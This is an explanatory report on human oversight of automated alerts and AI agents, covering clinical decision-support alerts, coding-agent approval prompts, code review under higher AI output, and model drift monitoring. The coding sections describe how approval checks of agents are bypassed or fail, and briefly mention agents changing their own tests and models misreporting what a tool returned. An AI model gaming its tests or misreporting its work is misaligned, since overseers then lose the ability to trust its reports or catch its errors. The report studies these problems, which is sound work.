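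The records allow a rare estimate of how well clinicians judged an AI system's alerts. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients with sepsis and, by subtraction, about 25% of those for patients without it. In detection theory, these rates give a d′ of about 1.2, which means clinicians could clearly tell correct alerts from false ones, though far from perfectly. The true d′ may be higher, because the retrospective definition of sepsis is imperfect and a patient may have developed sepsis only after the doctor dismissed the alert.

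Both overload and trust seem to have played a part. Clinicians were less likely to respond promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, but many admissions made no significant difference. Ancker's study had also found an effect for the number of alerts but not for the number of patients. Clinicians who had recently used TREWS were 22% more likely to respond in time, which could mean that familiarity built trust, or that people who liked the tool used it more.

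### Why a dismissed alert may do no harm

Doctors who dismiss most alerts may be judging them well. At the four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, so a doctor who judged every case correctly would have dismissed most of the alerts. With a less accurate model, the correct dismissal rate would be even higher.

Dismissing a correct alert can be harmless too. In the 2021 Michigan study, 660 of the 843 septic patients the model flagged had received timely antibiotics anyway. Clinicians may also have information that the software lacks, for example that a patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years without trouble. Ancker and colleagues did not review individual alerts and say they cannot conclude that fewer overrides would mean fewer inappropriate ones.

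To show harm, researchers have to examine the dismissed cases. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which experts reviewed patient records and judged which overrides of drug interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of harmful overload than any overall dismissal rate, although the review covered only one kind of interaction, which involved the blood thinner warfarin.

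Clinicians who dismiss few alerts may be accepting false ones. About half of the patients for whom clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert did not meet the retrospective definition of sepsis. Some may have had sepsis anyway, but others may have received antibiotics they didn't need, and the researchers had no measure of overprescribing.

### Computer prompts during colonoscopy

Colonoscopy offers a more direct measure of performance than clicks. The doctor, called an endoscopist, uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on the video as the camera moves, so the endoscopist has to judge each one within moments.

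*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their order in the endoscopist's day. With computer-aided software, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9% in the first three procedures and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rate was about 40% throughout the day. Detection with the software therefore fell to the unaided level in later procedures, but not below it.

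General tiredness should have lowered detection in both groups, so the stable rate without the software suggests a cause specific to the prompts. But the estimate for later procedures without the software is imprecise (95% confidence interval 32.9% to 49.5%), so detection may have declined in that group too. The published abstract also omits how the hospital decided which patients had AI-assisted examinations, and patients scheduled late in the day may have differed from those scheduled in the morning. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites the study as evidence of declining responsiveness to prompts, but Huang and colleagues counted adenomas and did not measure how endoscopists responded to each prompt.

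False prompts are a plausible cause. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* describes a study in which false prompts averaged 27.3 per procedure, most of them triggered by the bowel wall. At that rate, an endoscopist would see about 190 in a day of seven procedures.

*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* supports this explanation. It compared the systems in about 3,000 patients. Both had detected every lesion in standalone testing, but they differed in how often they raised false prompts. Only the system with the lower false-positive rate, 0.6%, significantly improved adenoma detection. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of accuracy, but a system that raises more false prompts also raises more prompts overall, so the study still can't separate the effect of distrust from that of overload.

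Not every hospital benefits from the software. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, in which experienced endoscopists had a detection rate of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it.

### Did endoscopists lose skill?

Even if prompts help, endoscopists might become worse at finding adenomas without them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and afterwards used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

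The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The endoscopists were experienced, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the decline.

Whether they lost skill is harder to establish. The study was observational and had no comparison centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. For example, the centres' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including 734 performed with AI. A busier schedule could lower detection by itself.

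Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate in AI-assisted examinations was 25.3%, lower than the endoscopists had achieved without AI before its introduction. If AI had weakened only unaided performance and still helped when switched on, one might expect the assisted rate to match or exceed the old level. Different patients or busier schedules might explain why both the assisted and unaided rates were lower after AI was introduced, or the software may have done little to help at these centres.

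Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The endoscopists may instead have searched less actively because they had grown used to waiting for a prompt. That would still harm patients when the software is off, but it might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow the same endoscopists for longer, ideally with a period of working entirely without AI again. Sebin and Karaman Sebin concluded in September 2026 that deskilling remains poorly quantified.

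### Remedies that remove work and remedies that move it

The simplest remedy is to show fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a children's hospital that removed irrelevant drug interaction alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%. For Epic's version 2, Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts about a patient for eight hours. The rule substantially reduced alerts at all four health systems, though the share that were correct stayed low. Wong and colleagues did not test it on a ward, where a nurse who dismissed the first alert might get no further alerts while the patient got worse.

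Tiering ranks alerts by severity and interrupts the doctor only for the more serious ones. In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two academic medical centres and found that doctors accepted 29% of interaction alerts at the centre with tiers and 10% at the one without. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%. But the software at the tiered centre did not let doctors continue past a severe alert unless they cancelled one of the drugs, so the 100% reflects this restriction more than renewed attention. Other differences between the two centres may also have contributed to the gap in acceptance rates.

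Some systems escalate an alert if a patient remains at risk. The Mayo Clinic piloted machine-learning alerts of this kind in four units, and staff there responded to deteriorating patients faster than in matched units without them. Staff can instead work down a list of patients ranked from highest risk to lowest and stop when they run out of time. This limits the work but leaves patients further down the list unreviewed. Wong and colleagues suggested a sepsis watchlist of this kind but did not test one.

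Software can also learn from past dismissals which alerts to hide, but clinicians may have been wrong to dismiss some of them. Because the clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, a model that always predicted dismissal would be more than 99% accurate and would hide every one of them. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians were more likely to dismiss correct sepsis alerts during evening and night shifts and for patients without typical symptoms. A filter trained on those dismissals could make the same mistakes permanent, because nobody would see the hidden alerts. A safer filter would learn from expert review or patients' outcomes, and a hospital could still show a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise hide.

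The evidence for these AI-based remedies is thin. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, note that single-site studies dominate the literature on AI-based decision support. They also describe a multicentre US study in which kidney-related drug alerts tailored to the patient's situation were associated with fewer inappropriate overrides. Their summaries warrant some caution because one mislabels Ancker's analysis of health records as a mixed-methods study.

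Triage sends alerts first to someone other than the clinicians who would respond to them. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports what is probably the largest test. The health system Kaiser Permanente introduced a deterioration model in stages at 19 Californian hospitals. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the records of patients whom the model flagged and contacted the hospital's rapid response team when they judged it necessary. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the programme was running than where it had not yet started (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

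The staged introduction let the researchers compare hospitals, but they did not randomize the order, and the result reflects the combined effect of the model, the remote nurses and the response procedure. Ward staff received fewer false alerts because Kaiser paid other nurses to read them, so triage moved the work rather than removing it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin make the same point about triage in general, citing a Swiss system that reduced physicians' alerts but shifted work elsewhere. A dedicated team with time to review alerts may well be better, but a small hospital may be unable to staff one, and the remote nurses can develop alert fatigue themselves.

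### Breast screening with fewer readings

An AI system did remove human work in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the randomised MASAI trial, the system gave each mammogram in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

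Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported on a trial of about 106,000 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. The AI group had 44% fewer readings than the other group. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with similar false-positive rates of 1.5% and 1.4%.

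Detecting more cancers might not help patients if the extra ones were harmless, or if single reading missed dangerous ones. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which are often more aggressive. In results published in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI group did no worse, which was all the trial was designed to establish.

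Several features of screening made this possible. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the system removed only second readings. It redistributed reading that radiologists already had to do, whereas a sepsis alert adds a task to a nurse's shift. The researchers also followed up every woman to find missed cancers, a check that most alert logs lack. The trial can't separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images, and it used one AI system, with experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. A screening programme that copies it would need to check that its own interval cancers don't increase, particularly after the supplier updates the model.

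## Approval and code review in software teams

When a software team's AI tools write code faster, the team has more to check. Much of the team's code may now come from coding agents, AI systems that plan a programming task, edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Developers supervise these agents by approving or refusing their actions while they work and reviewing the code once they have finished.

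### One task and the decisions it takes

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent's original default was to stop for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

Suppose a developer asks such an agent to stop a clinic's website from accepting appointments on public holidays. The task might go like this:

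| Step | Decisions for people |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes a plan | 1 |
| It installs a ready-made library of holiday dates | 1 |
| It edits three files | 3 |
| It writes a file of tests and runs them | 2 |
| One test fails, so it edits two files and runs the tests again | 3 |
| It creates a separate branch for the change, saves the change there and uploads it | 3 |
| The developer reads the code and submits it as a pull request | 1 |
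| A colleague reviews the pull request | 1 |

A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the team's shared code. This small task takes 15 decisions, 12 of which are answers to permission prompts. If the colleague asks for one correction, the total rises to 21, because the agent edits a file, runs the tests, and saves and uploads again, and both people look again.

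The prompts look similar but differ in importance. An edit on a separate branch is easy to undo, while installing a library can run a stranger's code on the developer's machine. The two final reviews need more thought than almost any earlier prompt.

### Approving almost everything

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. 62% of users had bypassed permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These habits matter because people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, according to Anthropic.

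A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, for the same reason that a clinician's override rate doesn't measure oversight. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. However, a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors users catch.

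As users gain experience, they more often let an agent act without approving each action themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, that share rises to over 40% among people with about 750 sessions or more, and the rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% after about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

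Users may tire of approval prompts, stop reading them and eventually switch them off. Alternatively, experienced users may have sensibly moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. The rising interruption rate favours the second explanation, but only weakly, because users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve each action can refuse the next one. Interruptions would therefore probably rise even if people were no more attentive. Anthropic also notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by the Greek Courier, that manual approval is the default, so part of the shift to automatic approval may reflect users giving Claude more independence as they learn what it can do.

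### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also tested attention more directly, using what amounts to a seeded error. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

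The result supports the explanation that attention lapses, at least for people who answer one prompt after another. If the testers refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. They would be much worse at recognising errors than the reluctant reviewer in the earlier detection-theory example, and even less willing to reject prompts.

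The testers had less reason to care than most developers do, because they worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own code. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous command's position. If it didn't, the people who had answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, and the decline would be weaker evidence of fatigue.

Anthropic published these results to explain a change to its product. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans run by default in auto mode, in which an automated classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had let through. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In Baum and Laux's terms,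 the developer's role changes from a gate to a switch.

The experiment doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe commands, which a fair comparison would need. Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks. An AI model also graded the harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be valuable.

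### How experienced developers check an agent

The argument that users step in when needed holds only if they notice when they are needed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they supervise coding agents. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. When they spotted a problem midway, correcting the agent often failed, and one developer said he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

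The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, wrote standing instructions about the project, and worked out a plan with it. They also divided large jobs into small tasks that they could test separately. Small tasks finish quickly, which may explain why the developers didn't monitor agents more closely.

For the finished code, the developers described four shortcuts:

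- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and checked the plan in place of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed file names, summaries and the agent's stated reasons for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

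The first shortcut fails when the agent departs from its plan. The second depends on who wrote the tests and what they cover. If the tests for the clinic's website cover Christmas and New Year but no holiday whose date changes each year, the agent's code could accept bookings on Easter Monday and still pass. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on programmers who use a coding agent. The experiment includes planted defects of this kind, which participants can find only by inspecting the code, reasoning about the requirements or running further tests. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that an agent may also change its own tests.

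One of the developers argued that the second shortcut could become a sound method, because nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure these covered everything the product should do. But listing every requirement in advance may be as hard as reviewing the program.

Not everyone used shortcuts for everything. One developer working on software that other teams depended on said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let agents work freely on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than people can read. They found that reading is slow because developers understand code less well when they haven't written it, and because they have to review the code again after each of the agent's fixes in case it changed something else.

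Interviews can show how people work but not how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and all of them used agents on fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since begun to work alone for longer. In Anthropic's usage data, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

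### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined what happens to code review when output rises quickly. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI. The company gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

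| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The rollout wasn't randomised, and in their main estimate He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to the developers' use of AI.

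The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

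Reviewers had twice as many pull requests to read, and these were typically larger, so they probably did not read each one as closely as before. A silent approval may still follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than the same author's other changes in the same month, after adjustment for size. Overall delays grew through 2025. They then shrank because more changes skipped review with written comments, not because reviewers had caught up. Among pull requests that did receive a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before output began to climb.

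#### Why flat revert rates say little

The company's code showed no obvious decline in quality. The share of pull requests that people merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes declined a little.

A merge rate doesn't show whether review still works, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a high one. A revert is better evidence because it happens after the merge, but it requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. People may notice fewer faults when fewer of them read the code. A security hole or a tangled design may also cause no visible trouble for months, and by then other code depends on it, which makes the change hard to undo.

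A rate can also stay flat while the number of faults grows. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were about 1.4 times as frequent as they would have been without AI, and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes might repair old faults or new ones that AI introduced, but He and colleagues had no records to distinguish the two. Once they compared the same developers' other changes, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage.

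The company is also an unusually favourable case, with many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools. Adoption had no statistically significant effect on output in repositories the company created before 2022. A company with older code might therefore see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on its reviewers.

#### Other field evidence

In several 2026 studies of public software projects, summarised by He and colleagues, agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's but accepted less often. The faster merges seem to contradict the delays at the company. One possible reason for the difference is that a public project can close a contribution it doesn't want, while a company usually keeps working on a colleague's change until it is fit to merge.

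The evidence on defects is also divided. Popescu and colleagues, cited by He's team, found that developers rewrote or deleted agents' code more often than other code. Liu and colleagues found that AI-generated code introduced technical debt, shortcuts that make later changes harder. By contrast, a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI help. None of these results measures how many defects reviewers catch.

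*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* also includes one practitioner's report that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. It cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which people completed a first task better with an agent but understood the code less well. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. A team could therefore pass every review and still find months later that nobody knows the code well enough to repair it.

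### The argument that agents wear down their reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue in four steps that the way companies now design and use agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them.

1. *Agents need supervision while they run.* They can delete data or expose private files, and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance to test it. Reviewing the final output comes too late for irreversible actions and misses some errors.
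2. *This supervision asks too much of people.* The user has to follow a fast stream of plans, commands and results while pursuing her own goal. The interface shows her what the agent is processing, and she has to work out for herself what matters.
3. *Using agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires.* People who delegate work practise it less, lose track of the situation and increasingly rely on quick judgements.
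4. *Developers' incentives make this worse.* They measure agents mainly by speed, accuracy and volume, and users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable systems that discourage doubt. If developers also treat approvals as a sign of success, careless ones can enter training data.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that supervising agents "degrades the overseer", and that developers should treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities.

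The second step has the best support. The planted-command experiment and He's data both suggest that people don't keep up, although neither tested whether better interfaces would help. The first step is less certain because it depends on what the agent can access. Reviewers could later undo most of what an agent does if it works on a disposable copy of the code, without access to the internet or customers' data.

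The third step matters most to the conclusion, but the evidence for it is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into earlier automation, users' own accounts, and early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. Writing an essay is very different from checking an agent. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, but that study shares an author with their paper and did not follow anyone over time. The testers who missed more dangerous commands later in a session may have recovered after a break, so their decline isn't evidence of a lasting loss. Balepur's finding is more relevant, but it concerns people's understanding of one program, not their general skill. Research that tested the same developers at intervals over a year or more, with and without an agent, could settle the question.

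#### Will users adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and will fade as people learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. If so, redesigning agents around today's difficulties would solve a temporary problem.

They reply first that agents are poorly compared to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise a step in a plan already under way. Second, they point to a growing number of reports from users who struggle to stay attentive. Finally, they argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and cite research in which stronger reasoning made models more likely to make up tools that do not exist or misreport what a tool had returned.

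The second reply is weak, since people who struggle now may still improve. The last is stronger, because a user who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again when the next model arrives. The usage data are a problem for both sides, because people clearly do adapt to agents, by approving more automatically and interrupting more often, but nobody has shown that these habits make them better at catching errors. People who had answered more prompts did worse with the planted command.

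### Batching, risk-based review and smaller changes

In batching, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all of it for a single decision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because a person can judge related actions better together. In a survey of 21 experienced users in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. These preferences don't show that batching improves review, and 13 of the same users worried about subtle bugs that pass review. The higher rejection rate for plans than for single commands is consistent with people thinking harder about larger decisions, but the two kinds of decision differ in too many ways for the comparison to test whether batching helps. Batching also can't protect against irreversible actions, because the person sees them only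 afterwards.

Risk-based review focuses people on the actions or changes most likely to do harm. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands, 5 of them dangerous. If a classifier flags 89% of the dangerous commands and 2% of the safe ones, the developer sees about 24 commands, and 18% of these are dangerous, compared with 0.5% if she reviewed all 1,000. The low-prevalence effect suggests that she would miss a smaller share of the dangerous commands she reviews. But about one in nine dangerous commands would never reach her.

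Anthropic's experiment compared a classifier with people who saw every prompt, but didn't examine how well people judge the commands that a classifier refers to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

For finished code, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that nobody reads. They also suggest setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. The company they studied had begun approving some changes automatically by the end of the study period, but its merge and revert rates are too crude to show whether it chose the right ones.

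The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found smaller changes easier to review and correct. This is plausible, since a reviewer can keep 20 lines in mind more easily than 200, but it rests on the developers' own accounts, and nobody counted the errors they caught. Splitting every pull request into three also gives reviewers three times as many to open, and each part may look harmless when the fault lies in how the parts fit together. At He's company, the share of pull requests with ten or fewer lines fell from 31% to 22%, so a team that wants small changes probably has to enforce a limit.

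A team could test any of these remedies on its own reviewers. Anthropic changed only the text of an approval prompt, so approving it could not run the dangerous command, and a team could do the same during ordinary work. It could also add known bugs to pull requests and compare how many its reviewers catch before and after it changes the process. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors, and suggest that repeated misses should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, such as performance evaluation.

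## Models that change after approval

A model's performance can change even when the model itself does not, which is called model drift. Drift is unplanned and often has no clear starting date, so a hospital has to keep checking for it. A model update changes the model itself on a known date, and whoever makes the update can test the new version first.

Researchers often use "drift" both for changes to a model and for changes in the data it receives. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses "fairness drift" for a changing gap in performance between groups of patients, whether the cause is a change in the patients or an update to the model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for the effect of changing data on performance, while other researchers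 reserve that term for a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. When a committee hears that a model has "drifted", it should therefore first ask whether the model itself has changed.

### Three quantities that can change

Let *X* be the information a model receives about a patient, and *Y* whether the predicted event happens.

- P(*X*) is the distribution of the inputs. During the pandemic, telephone consultations replaced many office visits at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), so a model that counts office visits received different inputs even for patients whose health had not changed.
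- P(*Y*) is how common the event is. The share of VA patients who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% in early 2017 to 3.0% in early 2021.
- P(*Y*|*X*) is how common the event is among patients with the same inputs. If surgeons adopt a safer technique, patients of the same age and with the same test results become less likely to die.

The three are connected, because the overall rate is the average of the rates for each kind of patient, weighted by how many there are:

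P(*Y*) = Σ P(*Y*|*x*) × P(*x*)

Suppose 20% of a hospital's surgical patients are 80 or older and 10% of them develop pneumonia, compared with 2% of younger patients. The overall rate is 3.6%. If the older group grows to 30% of patients, the overall rate rises to 4.4%, but a model that predicts 10% and 2% is still right about both groups. If better care instead halves the older patients' risk, the overall rate falls to 2.6% and the model predicts twice their actual risk.

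Only the second change makes the predictions wrong, but the first still affects the staff. If the alert threshold lies between 2% and 10%, they receive 50% more alerts. A correct model can therefore overload its reviewers when the patient population changes.

### How a hospital checks for drift

According to *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop*, hospitals that track their alerts may also track how well predicted risks match outcomes, and review the model if one of these figures crosses a set limit.

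The quickest check compares current inputs with the data used to build the model. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts divide an input into bands and compare the share of patients in each band then (*e*) and now (*a*):

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

For the ageing hospital above, the calculation might look like this:

| Age | Share when built (*e*) | Share now (*a*) | Contribution |
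|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 50 to 79 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 80 or older | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | 0.07 |

Williams and colleagues classify a PSI of 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate instability and anything higher as severe. By that standard this shift is small, although it increased the staff's alerts by half. If the youngest and oldest groups had swapped sizes, the PSI would be 0.28. The index measures how much an input has changed, regardless of how much the change matters to the model or its users.

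The next check is calibration, which is whether predicted risks match what happens. The simplest measure divides the number of observed events by the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives an example from 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, a risk score called EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.73. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, a ratio of 0.37. A patient deciding whether to have surgery then would have heard a risk nearly three times the actual rate.

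An overall ratio can hide errors that cancel out, such as predicting too much risk for men and too little for women, so analysts also calculate it for separate groups and levels of risk.

The third check is discrimination, or whether the model ranks patients who have the event above those who don't. It is usually measured with the AUC. Doubling every predicted risk would halve the ratio of observed to expected events, but the AUC would stay the same because the patients' order would not change. A model can therefore keep a good AUC while its predicted risks become badly wrong.

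This happened in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, using records from a hospital in the Perth area of Western Australia. Their model used information from triage, the first assessment in the emergency department, to predict which patients would need a bed. They built it on 133,814 visits in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. The average AUC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 measured when they built it. But its calibration error roughly quadrupled, from 0.012 to 0.047, and its forecast of the beds needed each day was off by an average of 7.4. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, so it would have falsely reassured bed managers, who need to know how many patients will need a bed.

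### The wait for outcomes

A hospital can compare inputs as soon as they arrive, but it can't check calibration or discrimination until it knows what happened to the patients. In Perth, that usually takes hours. The VA's model predicts events over 90 days. If it develops a fault on 1 January, the first affected patients don't complete their 90 days until 1 April. By then the VA, which updates the scores weekly, has scored more than five million veterans about 13 times. A committee that wants a full quarter's outcomes would have to wait until the end of June.

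This blind period is longer when events are few. If a hospital expects 20 events a month, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 11 to 29, an observed-to-expected ratio of about 0.55 to 1.45. The hospital needs nearly 100 expected events, about five months' worth, before chance variation shrinks to 20% either way.

The recorded outcomes may also be incomplete. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly checks of a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The center's records may miss patients readmitted elsewhere, so the model would seem to overpredict if more patients went to other hospitals. It would also seem to overpredict if staff acted on a correct warning and prevented the readmission.

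Clinicians may not notice a decline in the meantime, as the heart-sound experiment showed. The number of alerts is a cruder signal but is available immediately. Early in the pandemic, one sepsis model raised 43% more alerts, according to Davis and colleagues, and staff temporarily switched it off. Staff can't tell from a jump in alerts whether the model has become less accurate or the patients are sicker, but it is a good reason to investigate.

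### When drift alarms become noise

Monitoring can create its own alert fatigue. Suppose a hospital tests 20 inputs for each of 10 models every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Its analysts would receive about 10 false alarms a month even if nothing had changed.

Alarms can be just as distracting when the changes are real. In Perth, the PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. The complaints had changed, and the model's calibration got worse over the period. But when an alarm is almost always on, people can't use it to tell which quarter requires action.

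Davis and colleagues used a narrower trigger. They built three models on 2013 data to predict readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them on about 1.57 million VA operations from 2014 to 2023. A drift detector raised an alarm only if a model's calibration got worse. A second procedure then chose the smallest adequate correction, which could be none. Over ten years, the system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. A person could realistically review those 12 changes. However, such a trigger has to wait for outcomes, while an input check may give earlier warning.

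Who receives the alarm also matters. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) recommends real-time alerts to the model's users if a change in performance is expected to harm care. On a busy ward, such an alert would compete for attention with the model's own alerts, which it is meant to qualify. An analyst could investigate first and tell the ward only if staff need to do something differently.

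### A national model whose flags became less accurate

Kolla and colleagues studied the VA's Care Assessment Needs score, which predicts whether a patient will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. They recalculated scores for every December from 2016 to 2020 and checked which patients had been hospitalised or died by the following March. The data included 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million veterans. Their main results concern the 10% of patients with the highest scores, whom several VA programmes treat as high-risk.

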